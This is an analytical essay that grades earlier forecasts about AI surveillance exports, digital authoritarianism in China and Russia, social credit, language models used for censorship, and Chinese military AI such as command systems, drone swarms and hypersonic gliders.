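More than 500 gigabytes of internal documents came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge sells equipment that inspects the data passing through a country's networks. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, Geedge's customers can use the equipment to filter content, slow connections, cut off the internet, and block the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to avoid controls.

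The documents name Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia as foreign customers. Chinascope's *Largest Ever Great Firewall Leak Reveals China’s Exporting Internet Censorship Abroad* adds a fifth, identified only by the code A24. In Pakistan the system can track a person's activity by SIM card.

Weber correctly identified people who would be involved in later exports. His 2018 chapter mentions that China sent Fang Binxing, the "father" of the Great Firewall, to Russia to share its methods. Fang co-founded Geedge that same year, and Kazakhstan became its first client. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how Weber's forecast could come true. Once a government has Geedge's platform, software updates can add features that the company first tested inside China.

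The documents also support the fear that Chinese companies would gain access to foreign data. Hillman and McCalpin had expected Huawei to gain such access, and Shahbaz had reported that Zimbabwe would send millions of citizens' biometric records to CloudWalk. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge's staff managed foreign systems remotely from China and shared data about those countries' internet users with students at the laboratory. This doesn't show that Huawei did the same.

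Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* concludes that the leak affirms experts' earlier fears. The leak does prove that Chinese companies export this kind of censorship. But exporting it to five foreign governments in seven years is far from exporting it "globally", even if other Chinese companies sell similar systems and no leak has revealed those sales. Cameras and face recognition spread much more widely, so Weber's forecast was partly right.

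None of the 2019 lists could have revealed much of this. Feldstein's entry for Kazakhstan names Huawei and two Russian companies, and Ethiopia does not appear in his index. This is partly because his definition did not cover the inspection of internet traffic, and partly because a method that relies on public sources will miss contracts that both sides want to hide.

Western companies also sold surveillance systems. Pakistan had earlier bought an $18.5 million monitoring system from the Canadian company Sandvine. Geedge later replaced Sandvine and apparently reused its hardware. This is slight evidence against Hillman and McCalpin's suggestion that high replacement costs might lock countries in to Huawei, since Pakistan apparently changed suppliers without replacing all its equipment.

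A group of newsrooms, including Follow the Money, also traced links between Geedge and European companies. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025), the French company Thales replied that it had nothing to do with the surveillance function of Geedge's product.

### Russia's interception system

Russia exported a cheaper method that depended less on AI. Robert Morgus described it in another chapter of the volume by Ahmed and colleagues. Russian law requires internet providers to install equipment for SORM, the System for Operative Investigative Activities. The equipment copies all traffic on the provider's network and sends it to servers run by the FSB, Russia's security service. Officers need a warrant to retrieve the content of messages, but they don't have to show it to the provider. They need no warrant for metadata,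 such as who contacted whom.

SORM depends on law as much as on equipment, because a country can use it lawfully only if its own rules oblige providers to cooperate in this way. Former Soviet states often had suitable laws already. Morgus cited Jaclyn Kerr's finding that at least nine of them had copied parts of the Russian system by early 2018. He thought Russian companies had had little success elsewhere, and called Russia's ability to spread authoritarianism through trade "minute" compared with China's.

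Customer lists make the Russian reach look wider. Protei, a company that makes SORM equipment, claimed more than 300 customers in 26 countries. Only 15 countries emerged from the Soviet Union, so at least 11 of those countries must have been outside the former Soviet Union, and Morgus names customers in Bahrain, Iraq, Tunisia and elsewhere. But Protei also sells ordinary telephone-network equipment, so a customer may not have bought an interception system.

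Most of what Morgus wrote describes 2018 and gives no date or number for further spread, so it can't be graded as a forecast. The market did become harder for Russian sellers in at least one country, Ukraine, which was a customer of two of the companies he named. Further sales there are very hard to imagine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

Morgus also expected Russian and Chinese companies to compete, especially in Central Asia. They did in Kazakhstan, which had Russian analysis software and was where Geedge made its first foreign sale. By Weber's account, Chinese companies were updating old SORM equipment in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan by 2014, so the two countries' systems can also work together.

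Weber argued in 2017 that China's model of internet control would prevail over Russia's. China is far ahead in cameras and face recognition. The result is less clear in internet control, because nine former Soviet states copied parts of the Russian system, while the leak shows only five foreign governments using Geedge's system.

### Grades for the surveillance forecasts

Every grade here is new, and two of the claims describe 2019.

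| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein, 2019: the number of sub-Saharan countries with AI surveillance will likely rise | 0.75 | Countries with any of his three 2019 categories by December 2026 | Right, inferred from the world total |
| Feldstein, 2019: Chinese companies are the leading suppliers | – | Export deals and buying countries, 2008–2021 | Right |
| Feldstein, 2019: a country's political system is a poor predictor of adoption | – | Adoption from any supplier, and purchases from China | Partly right; it does help to predict purchases from China |
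| Shahbaz, 2018: AI will inevitably reach governments that want it for authoritarian ends | 0.95 | One such government using AI surveillance | Right, but already true in 2018 |
| Hillman and McCalpin, 2019: Huawei is poised to capture market share in developing economies | 0.75 | Huawei's share of safe-city sales | Not gradable; they gave no starting share |
| Hillman and McCalpin, 2019: replacement costs may lock countries in | – | None | Not gradable ("may") |
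| Weber, 2017: China's model of internet control will prevail over Russia's | 0.95 | Countries using each system by December 2026 | Partly right; China leads in cameras, but not clearly in internet control |
| Weber, 2018: Chinese security practices will soon be seen globally | 0.95 | Spread of face recognition and of national internet filters by December 2026 | Partly right; face recognition spread widely, and the leak shows five foreign buyers of the filter |
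| Steckman, 2018: China will continue to invest in AI and market it abroad | 0.95 | Chinese AI on sale abroad in December 2026 | Right |
| Steckman, 2018: China will change its reputation from cheap goods to high-quality technology | 0.95 | None; she named no measure of reputation | Not gradable |
| Morgus, 2018: Russia's system spreads mainly among its neighbours | – | None; he gave no later date or number | Not gradable as a forecast |
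| Morgus, 2018: Russian and Chinese suppliers are likely to compete, especially in Central Asia | 0.75 | Both sell to the same government | Right; Kazakhstan bought from both |

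## Forecasts that AI would strengthen and spread authoritarian rule

Nicholas Wright theorized that surveillance technology would help governments stay in power and that other governments would copy the method. Lists of contracts show which governments bought the technology, but not whether it helped them stay in power.

### Wright's theory

Wright set out the theory in a July 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that for decades most political theorists had believed rulers could either repress their people and stay poor or liberate them and get rich. He argued that AI could let rulers avoid this choice because it had become better at perception, which made it suitable for surveillance and censorship. A government could censor particular topics while leaving commercial information alone, and predict who might cause trouble much as online shops predict what a customer will buy.

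In the book edition of his volume, Wright explained why a state could do this better than a company. Phones and cameras supply a lot of data about behaviour, and tax, medical and criminal records can serve as the labels that learning systems need. Often only governments hold those records or control access to them. A program could learn which patterns of phone use go with a criminal record, then look for the same patterns in people without a record.

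Wright thought the mere existence of such a system would help rulers, because people who expect to be watched censor themselves. He called self-censorship perhaps the most important disciplinary tool of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He also cited psychological research showing that behaviour can change beliefs. For example, people's attitudes to seat belts changed when governments made wearing them compulsory.

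Wright claimed only that digital authoritarianism would look plausible enough for some governments to try it, not that it would work in the long run. This central claim is nearly impossible to grade, because a system can look plausible for decades while performing badly. But several of its parts can be checked: whether China built the scoring system he described, whether AI helped police suppress unrest, whether China grew richer without liberalising, and whether countries that bought the technology became more repressive.

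In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, a Brookings policy brief, Polyakova and Meserole (2019) compared the Chinese model with a cheaper Russian one. China filtered the internet and was adding AI to a huge network of cameras. Russia relied more on repressive laws, intimidation of internet companies, and disinformation. Polyakova and Meserole expected demand for the Chinese model to grow as the products improved and became cheaper. But they thought the Russian model "may prove to be more adaptable", because far more countries have money and technical skill on Russia's level than on China's.

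### What became of social credit

In 2014 China's State Council announced a plan for a national social credit system by 2020. Wright wrote in his essay that the system "will compute an integrated grade" for every citizen's conduct, but in the book edition he referred more cautiously to "various metrics". Polyakova and Meserole thought the 2020 deadline was probably infeasible, because combining bank data, hospital records, movements and online activity into one score was still mostly an aspiration.

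Shazeda Ahmed had already found good reasons for doubt when she studied "credit cities" for her chapter in Wright's volume. In these cities, local governments and technology companies shared data to judge how trustworthy people and businesses were. In Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million, residents started with 100 "Osmanthus Points" and could reach 200 by giving blood, volunteering or winning awards. Appearing on a government blacklist lowered the score, but the only penalty for a low score seemed to be missing out on benefits. In Fuzhou, people with good ratings could rent umbrellas without a deposit, among other rewards.

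Ahmed found that these projects used little or no AI. Their main problems were poor data and departments that would not share theirs. A new cybersecurity law may have made departments even more reluctant, since they feared punishment if shared data leaked. At a summit on credit cities, 81 percent of the mayors surveyed thought it would probably take about ten more years to fully realise the idea.

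Lawrence Freedman gave a very different account in his opening remarks to the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, writing that China was starting a vast experiment that aimed to use AI to check whether individuals followed the party line, and to reward or punish them. Ahmed's account is better evidence because she examined how particular schemes worked.

In her chapter, Samantha Hoffman questioned how new this was. The Communist Party had long practised what it called "social management", and its theorists had wanted to automate it since the late 1970s. In 2001 and 2002 cities such as Shanghai began dividing neighbourhoods into grids, each with managers who collected information and dealt with problems early. A separate project linked police databases across the country. Social credit was the next stage of this work.

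Hoffman also pointed out that officials who run a surveillance system can use it against rivals inside the Party, as the former security chief Zhou Yongkang apparently did. Better software wouldn't remove this weakness. The Party can demand loyalty from these officials, but it accepts no outside check on them.

China had no national social credit score by the end of 2020. That December, the State Council told local governments to limit what they recorded and to punish people only where the law allowed it. The system is now mostly a collection of company records, regulators' files and blacklists. The best-known blacklist bars people who have defied court judgments from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. This is a serious penalty, but it is imposed for a specific offence rather than calculated from a person's whole life. In March 2025, the central authorities were still issuing guidelines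 on unifying the rules and sharing the data.

Wright's forecast of an integrated grade was therefore bad, with a Brier score of 0.90. Polyakova and Meserole were right about the deadline. But we can infer little about the rest of Wright's theory from the failure of social credit, because the police were building their own surveillance systems.

### Protests and police purchases in China

The best test of whether AI helps an authoritarian government is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied face recognition in Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. They combined a database of protests, public demands and threats, drawn from news reports, with records of what local governments bought. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to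 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

Beraja and colleagues first asked whether police bought more face recognition after unrest. In simplified form, they estimated:

Police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as one city always buying more than another. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once. The estimate of β was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

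Something else, such as rapid local growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that the weather helps to explain. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy face-recognition software. If purchases also rise after this unrest, it is more likely that the unrest caused them. This method gave estimates of 0.35 to 0.38.

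These higher figures call for caution because the method splits the data at random and the published table uses only one split. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, not much above the simple one. Weather alone also didn't predict local unrest well, so the researchers had to combine it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Police fairly clearly bought more after unrest, but the size of the increase is less certain.

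Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison of prefectures would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by other government bodies made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities. It could partly reflect censorship, though, if the cities that bought the most AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news.

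The study is also relevant to Wright's claim that control and prosperity can go together. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a face-recognition company had produced about ten (49 percent) more software products than it otherwise would have. Many were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other companies lost out.

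That is good evidence that repression can help one industry, but it doesn't show that AI made China rich or kept it stable. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. China's economy kept growing after 2018, and the Communist Party stayed in control, but both had been true for decades before deep learning. Anyone extending the trend would have forecast the same.

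China's protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 suggest that surveillance was more useful for finding protesters than for predicting protests. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, despite some of the densest camera coverage in the world. Police did not stop the crowds from forming, but they later traced many of the participants, partly through their phones. Within two weeks of the protests, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

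Xinjiang is closer to what Wright described. By 2018 the authorities there were using checkpoints, phone spyware and combined databases to decide which members of the mostly Muslim Uyghur ethnic group were "unsafe", and they sent many of those people to camps. But this required a very large police force and mass detention as well as software. Wright wrote that Beijing could extend the system to the whole country if it wanted, but it has not done so.

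### Whether importing the technology changed politics

The effect of Chinese technology abroad is much harder to measure because governments tend to buy it when they feel threatened. A threatened government may also arrest opponents, close newspapers and postpone elections. The country's democracy score would then fall after the purchase even if the technology had no effect.

A study of AI exports by the *AI-tocracy* economists has this problem. It found that when autocracies and weak democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI, the quality of their institutions declined over the same period. But these countries bought more in years of unrest, so unrest may explain both the imports and the decline. There is no equivalent of the Chinese weather data for comparing whole countries, and most countries bought only a few systems.

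Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that Huawei projects made digital repression easier in autocracies but not in democracies, where courts, privacy laws and civil society could restrain the government. This fits an argument in the defence publication War on the Rocks that local politics shapes demand for the technology, and how governments use it, more than Chinese strategy does. It also fits James Lewis's objection to the export theory. Lewis wrote that AI surveillance works in China because it is combined with powerful institutions of social control, which almost all other countries lack and China cannot export.

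Several of Wright's examples support Lewis. Wright named Zambia among the countries that had received Chinese surveillance or censorship equipment, and its president lost the 2021 election to the opposition. He reported Chinese help for censors in Sri Lanka, where mass protests drove the president out of the country in 2022. Malaysian law enforcement had bought wearable cameras with face recognition, and Malaysia changed governments through elections in 2018 and 2022. Zimbabwe's ruling party is still in power, but it has governed since 1980. These cases show that buying the technology gave rulers little security, though they don't show that it had no effect.

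The global decline of democracy is also weak evidence for the theory. Freedom House has recorded a long decline, which Wright himself dates to around 2006, six years before the breakthrough in deep learning. AI may have made the decline worse, but it can't have started it.

Wright thought established democracies were unlikely to allow routine, unrestricted linking of citizens' tax, medical and police records. His forecast has mostly held up, but less securely than he expected. In March 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to share data more freely, and the tax authority then agreed to give immigration officers information about some taxpayers. Opponents challenged the sharing in court, which is the kind of resistance Wright was counting on.

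### Language models as censors

Wright expected governments to start with large human staffs in their surveillance systems, because the AI of 2018 handled context poorly, and to gradually cut staff as the software improved. Language models have made such cuts much more practical.

Older censorship software mostly looked for banned words, which Chinese internet users avoided with puns, homophones and historical allusions. A language model can flag posts by their overall meaning, even if they contain no obvious keyword, after an official describes a topic, such as complaints about corrupt local police, in ordinary language. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples prepared for such a model. The subjects included pollution, fraud, labour disputes and political satire as well as Taiwan.

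Monitoring has changed in a similar way, because language models can now summarise thousands of posts in several languages, a job that used to require many translators. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for tracking posts about protests in Western countries.

Language models also created a new problem for censors, because a chatbot trained on the open internet learns about banned subjects. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical requirements issued in February 2024, developers should test this with two sets of questions. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. This closely resembles the selective censorship that Wright described, which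 blocks political content while leaving useful information available.

None of this shows how well the new censorship works or how many people it has replaced. Open-weight models also make the spread of such methods harder to track, because a government can use one without signing a contract that a researcher could find.

### Russia moves towards the Chinese model

In her chapter for Wright's volume, Jaclyn Kerr described a Russian system that mostly avoided systematic blocking. Russia had kept a blacklist of websites since 2012 but used it sparingly, punishing a few offenders to deter others. The government relied heavily on vague laws, including one that required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow media rules. Businessmen friendly to the government took over companies that caused it trouble, paid commenters flooded discussions, and cyberattacks made websites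 critical of the government fail in ways that looked like technical faults. These methods let the government influence opinion while the internet still seemed fairly free.

Kerr thought Russia's model would likely be easier for other countries to copy than China's. But she warned against treating it as a finished design, since it sometimes seemed to result from failed attempts at stricter censorship. The clearest failure was in April 2018, when Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram. According to Polyakova and Meserole, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked at least 18 million internet addresses, which disrupted banks and transport, while Telegram kept working.

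Freedman went further, writing that Russia had neither the capacity nor the political structures to follow China's example. Polyakova and Meserole thought that the "sovereign internet" required by a Russian law of May 2019 would be "costly if not impossible" to build. In *Is Russia getting its model for digital authoritarianism from China?*, an interview with the media scholar Maria Repnikova, Noubel (2020) noted that pro-government Russians often justified a sovereign internet by pointing to China.

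The law gave Roskomnadzor a much better way to restrict websites. Previously it had sent internet providers lists of banned addresses and relied on them to do the blocking. Now providers had to install equipment that inspects traffic and recognises which service it belongs to, and Roskomnadzor could control this equipment centrally. It first used the equipment on a large scale in March 2021, to slow down Twitter, but the filter looked for Twitter's short address, t.co, and so also slowed other sites whose addresses contain that string, such as microsoft.com.

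Blocking became systematic after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which had all been open when Polyakova and Meserole wrote. It slowed YouTube heavily from the summer of 2024 and blocked the messaging app Signal that August. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger. Many Russians still used virtual private networks to get around the blocks, and by the end of 2025 Russia had not cut the whole country off from the foreign internet.

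Russia also used face recognition. Polyakova and Meserole reported in 2019 that at least 105,000 of Moscow's roughly 170,000 cameras had it. That August, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found him a few days later, apparently with the help of face recognition. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Police later used the metro's face recognition system to stop known activists before demonstrations and to find men avoiding military service.

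Freedman's forecast was only partly right. Russia has not built anything that scores and rewards citizens, but China has no national system of that kind either. Russia did follow China in internet filtering and camera surveillance. Freedman seems to have underestimated how much a government can do with inspection equipment and a law that forces providers to install it.

Kerr described Russia accurately in 2018, but the subtle model didn't last there. Even so, that model has probably spread further than China's. Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, for example, passed laws in 2024 resembling Russia's rules on "foreign agents", which stigmatise organisations that receive money from abroad. Such laws need no filtering equipment. The leaked documents on exports of China's filter name only five foreign customers, but nobody has counted the users of both models with the same method.

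### Grades for the political forecasts

All of these grades are new. Several are provisional because many of the claims are about causes, which are harder to establish than sales or test scores.

| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 2018: AI will offer authoritarian countries a plausible alternative to liberal democracy | 0.95 | None; a model can look plausible without working | Not gradable |
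| Wright, 2018: social credit will compute an integrated grade for every citizen | 0.95 | A national score for individuals by December 2026 | Wrong |
| Wright, 2018: new technology will enable high levels of social control at a reasonable cost | 0.95 | Less unrest where police have more AI, and what it cost | Partly right; AI reduced unrest in the Chinese data, but nobody has measured the full cost |
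| Wright, 2018: AI will allow predictive control of potential dissenters | 0.95 | Police use data to pick out people before they act, and this prevents protests | Partly right; they did so in Xinjiang by 2018, but failed to prevent the 2022 protests |
| Wright, 2018: liberal democracies are unlikely to allow unrestricted linking of citizens' records | 0.20 that they do | Routine linking of tax, medical and police records in an established democracy | Right, provisionally; the United States moved in that direction in 2025 |
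| Polyakova and Meserole, 2019: the 2020 deadline for social credit will likely prove infeasible | 0.75 | A national score by the end of 2020 | Right |
| Polyakova and Meserole, 2019: demand for China's model will likely only grow | 0.75 | Sales of Chinese surveillance systems, and governments adopting Chinese methods of rule | Partly right; sales grew, but there is little evidence that buyers adopted the methods |
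| Polyakova and Meserole, 2019: Russia's model may prove more adaptable | – | None | Not gradable ("may") |
| Polyakova and Meserole, 2019: Russia's sovereign internet will be costly if not impossible | 0.95 | Central filtering, and the ability to isolate the whole country | Partly right; filtering proved possible, but full isolation is unproven |
| Ahmed, 2018: credit cities use little AI and struggle to share data | – | Conditions in 2018 | Right |
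| Hoffman, 2017, reprinted 2018: China's tools of social management will only become more advanced | 0.95 | Tools available to police and censors by December 2026 | Right, but a simple trend would have predicted it |
| Lewis, 2018: AI surveillance depends on institutions that China cannot export | – | Political results in countries that bought it | Partly right; Zambia and Sri Lanka fit, but autocracies with strong security services can use it |
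| Lewis, 2018: surveillance and nationalism will reduce China's influence abroad | 0.95 | None; he named no measure of influence | Not gradable |
| Kerr, 2018: Russia controls information without systematic blocking | – | Conditions in 2018 | Right; Russia changed course from 2022 |
| Kerr, 2018: Russia's model is likely to be easier to copy than China's | 0.75 | Countries adopting similar laws, compared with those buying a national filter | Right, provisionally |
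| Kerr, 2018: if limited censorship keeps working, Russia will more likely use AI for propaganda than for blanket censorship | – | Russian uses of AI by December 2026 | Not gradable; Russia abandoned limited censorship |
| Freedman, 2018: Russia cannot follow China's example | – | Scoring of citizens, network filtering and face recognition in Russia | Partly right; Russia has no scoring system but built the other two |

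## Forecasts of Chinese military AI drawn from doctrine and journals

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about the AI systems it owns, but its officers and engineers write a great deal about the wars they expect to fight. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) puts this output at thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles, most of them in Chinese. In 2017 and 2018, Elsa Kania and Lora Saalman used this literature to forecast what the PLA would do with AI. This literature was a good guide to the PLA's goals but did not reliably predict what it would get.

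### What the analysts read

Kania worked from official plans, news reports, academic articles, patents and notices of research funding, which are not equally trustworthy. A commentary by the Joint Staff Department, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission at the top of the PLA, is good evidence of what the leadership wants, while an article by a single officer may reflect only that officer's views. Technical papers and patents show which problems engineers are working on, but not whether the solutions work outside a laboratory.

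The best evidence for forecasting from doctrine and journals is that it gave early notice of official policy. In February 2017, Kania told the US-China commission that the PLA hoped to move beyond "informatized" warfare towards "intelligentization" (*Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). That October, Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization at the Communist Party's congress. The 2019 defence white paper and the next five-year plan repeated the goal.

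Details were much harder to find. Kania wrote in 2017 that the PLA seemed to have no formal strategy for AI and that its officers probably disagreed with one another. According to Bresnick, the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare by 2024, and the term's definition remained deliberately vague. Kania also expected much of the work on cyber and electronic warfare to come from the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA has since split into three.

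### AlphaGo and the battlefield singularity

Kania thought AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol at the board game Go had influenced the PLA's ideas about AI more than any war had. After the match, the PLA held seminars on what the result meant for commanders. The Joint Staff Department wrote that the win showed the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support.

The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which combat outpaces human decisions, and the idea comes from the same period. Her summary cites an article that Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on 18 March 2016, three days after the match ended. Chen expected that commanders would have to hand many decisions to machines once combat reached that point. In her chapter for the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, Kania reported the same expectation in several other PLA writings. Others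 in the PLA therefore shared Chen's view, but it was not a plan, and Kania did not present it as one.

PLA researchers also closely studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Deep Green was meant to suggest courses of action to a commander, predict their outcomes and help compare them. Kania wrote in 2017 that a comparable system could be within the PLA's reach in the foreseeable future. But the Pentagon eventually stopped funding Deep Green, and Chinese interest in an unfinished American project is weak evidence that China could complete one.

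Liu Zhong's work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology is better evidence. Liu specialized in command systems, and Liu's team had been trying to automate parts of command since 2006. By December 2015 the team had reportedly finished a new system, which some units received at least as an experiment. State media praised the system as an "external brain" for commanders.

That report also warrants some caution. Kania's sources include profiles of Liu in *People's Daily*, *China Daily* and Xinhua, all published on 28 or 29 December 2015. The three state outlets' praise for Liu looks like one publicity campaign, so the profiles should count as one source. The system's official name also includes "Advanced Concepts Demonstration", which suggests it was a prototype.

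### What a command system would learn from

The PLA's own newspaper complained that some officers had "five incapables", meaning they could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make sound operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Kania thought AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around such weaknesses.

But a learning system needs examples, and the PLA has no recent combat experience to draw them from. Researchers at its National Defense University and in the Strategic Support Force tried to generate data from war games instead. In September 2017, the program CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by seven games to one in a national contest at the university. But war games suit AI better than real combat does, because they have fixed rules and a clear winner and a program can play them many times.

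Herbert Lin of Stanford explained the difficulty in another chapter of the volume by Ahmed and colleagues. If a program trained to name a dog's breed from a photograph is shown a dolphin, it should report that the picture is outside its competence. Many programs will name a breed anyway, because it is hard to define in advance how different an input must be to count as new.

A command system trained on simulated battles could fail in the same way if an enemy did something the simulations had left out. It would still recommend a plan, and the commander might not realise it was worthless. Lin was writing about all armed forces, but the problem is probably worse for one that has fought no recent wars against which to check its simulations.

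Kania predicted most of this. She forecast that efforts to use AI in operational command would continue to face major challenges for the foreseeable future, and listed the shortage of data first among them.

### What Chinese experts wrote later

Bresnick tested the optimistic picture by examining the problems Chinese specialists described. He searched a Chinese database for articles published from 2020 to 2022, read 130 about military AI in full, and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Of these, 20 came from authors in the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The other 11 had authors elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

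Many of the authors thought the PLA was still behind the American military. They worried about keeping networks secure, maintaining communications in an intense war, and building AI that soldiers could trust. They also described problems with military data, advanced sensors, technical standards and testing. Kania had already written in 2017 that the PLA might struggle to collect, manage and share the data its algorithms needed.

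These articles are useful because they were written for colleagues in China, who would have noticed gross exaggeration. But open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness. If an article called for better sensors, he took it as evidence that the existing ones were inadequate. That is often a fair reading, but engineers also ask for better sensors when the old ones work well, so this rule may make the PLA look weaker than it is. The other 71 articles, more than half of the total, did not discuss obstacles in this way.

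The writers may also have been out of date or uninformed, since many had no access to secret programmes. Their accounts are still better evidence about the PLA's difficulties than an article predicting how AI will transform war. People who want funding for military AI have more reason to promise a transformation than to explain why it is late.

### Taking people out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. A person *in* the loop approves each attack, and a person *on* the loop supervises the machine and can stop it. If the person is *out* of the loop, the machine acts alone. The boundaries are not always clear. Kania asked whether somebody who approves a target is really in control if software has selected and interpreted all the intelligence about it.

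Her best-known claim was that the PLA "could prove less adverse" than the American military to taking people out of the loop. She also wrote that the PLA seemed unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Only the second claim is firm enough to grade, though readers looking for a warning tend to remember the first.

Both statements rest on the PLA's habit of centralising command. Senior officers distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. Kania reasoned that such leaders might prefer a machine to an unreliable junior officer. But she added that leaders who dislike delegating to people might also dislike delegating to machines. Her reasoning allows for either more autonomy or less, so whatever the PLA does will tell us little about whether it was sound.

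Kania quotes a prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak part of the machine. She found a different view in PLA writings. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to combine people and machines.

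Later articles also fit Work's prediction badly. Many of the experts in Bresnick's study worried that AI that was not trustworthy enough could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own side, and some thought it would perform badly in combat. In 2017 Kania had found only limited discussion of legal and ethical problems in PLA writings, and she expected such concerns to constrain the PLA less than the United States. The discussion was livelier by 2022, but that doesn't show that the PLA will give its machines less autonomy, because the officers who write about risks may not be the ones who decide.

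### Swarms and aircraft carriers

Kania testified that Chinese drones would probably carry out reconnaissance, strikes, electronic warfare and communications relay. This was a fairly safe forecast, because the PLA already had drones for all of these jobs. The BZK-005, for example, had flown surveillance missions over the East and South China Seas, and the GJ-1 could find and attack targets.

Her forecast about swarms was bolder. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one operator can direct the group instead of steering each machine. Kania wrote that the PLA might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. The arithmetic behind this idea is simple. If a ship can engage at most m drones before they arrive, and stops each of those with probability p, then the number that get through from a larger swarm of n is on average:

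Drones getting through = n − m × p

Suppose a ship can engage 60 drones and stops 90 percent of those it engages. If 60 attack, about six get through. If 100 attack, the ship still stops only 54, and 46 get through, because every drone beyond the first 60 reaches the target. A drone may also cost far less than the missile used against it.

There was good evidence of Chinese interest in drone swarms. CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. A private company flew 1,000 drones at an air show in Guangzhou, but Kania rightly noted that it was unclear how sophisticated that display was. Drones in a light show can each follow a path computed beforehand, which requires no decisions in flight.

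None of these tests shows that a swarm could reach a carrier. Small drones carry light warheads and have short ranges, so a ship or a larger aircraft would have to bring them close. The drones would then have to find a moving ship and keep communicating while the Americans jammed their signals. Kania told the commission in 2017 that Chinese drone makers still had trouble with engines, data links and sensors. The experts in Bresnick's study were still worried about communications and sensors several years later. A swarm attack on a carrier remains plausible, but a forecast worded as "may seek to use" is too weak to grade.

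### Hypersonic gliders and neural networks

Saalman used technical papers more systematically, examining more than 300 recent Chinese papers and articles on hypersonic glide vehicles for her chapter in the volume by Ahmed and colleagues. A rocket releases these vehicles at high altitude, and they glide towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. They can turn on the way, which makes them hard to intercept.

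Steering it is difficult because the speed, the heat and the density of the air all change quickly during the dive. A controller with fixed settings may suit one part of the flight and fail in the next. Many of the papers therefore add a small neural network to estimate the error in the controller's model of the vehicle. One common type, the radial basis function network, usually has this form:

Estimated error at state x = Σ wᵢ × exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

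Here x is the vehicle's current state, such as its speed and angle, and each cᵢ is a reference state. The exponential term is close to 1 when x is near cᵢ and falls toward 0 as x moves away, at a rate set by σ. During the flight, the controller adjusts the weights wᵢ so that the estimate matches the observed errors, and corrects the steering accordingly.

This is a modest use of AI, since the network helps a vehicle stay stable and does not choose targets. Saalman notes that foreign engineers studied neural networks for weapons in the 1990s and considered them risky but potentially very rewarding. Her papers do support her argument that Chinese engineers were doing original work, often together, and increasingly building on one another's results instead of foreign ones.

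Saalman inferred from a change in the subjects of Chinese papers that China's policy of "active defense" might be giving way to a stronger offence. Five to ten years earlier, the papers had mostly described foreign programmes and looked for countermeasures. The recent ones mostly covered ways to get Chinese gliders through missile defences, and only one technical study explicitly aimed to improve interception.

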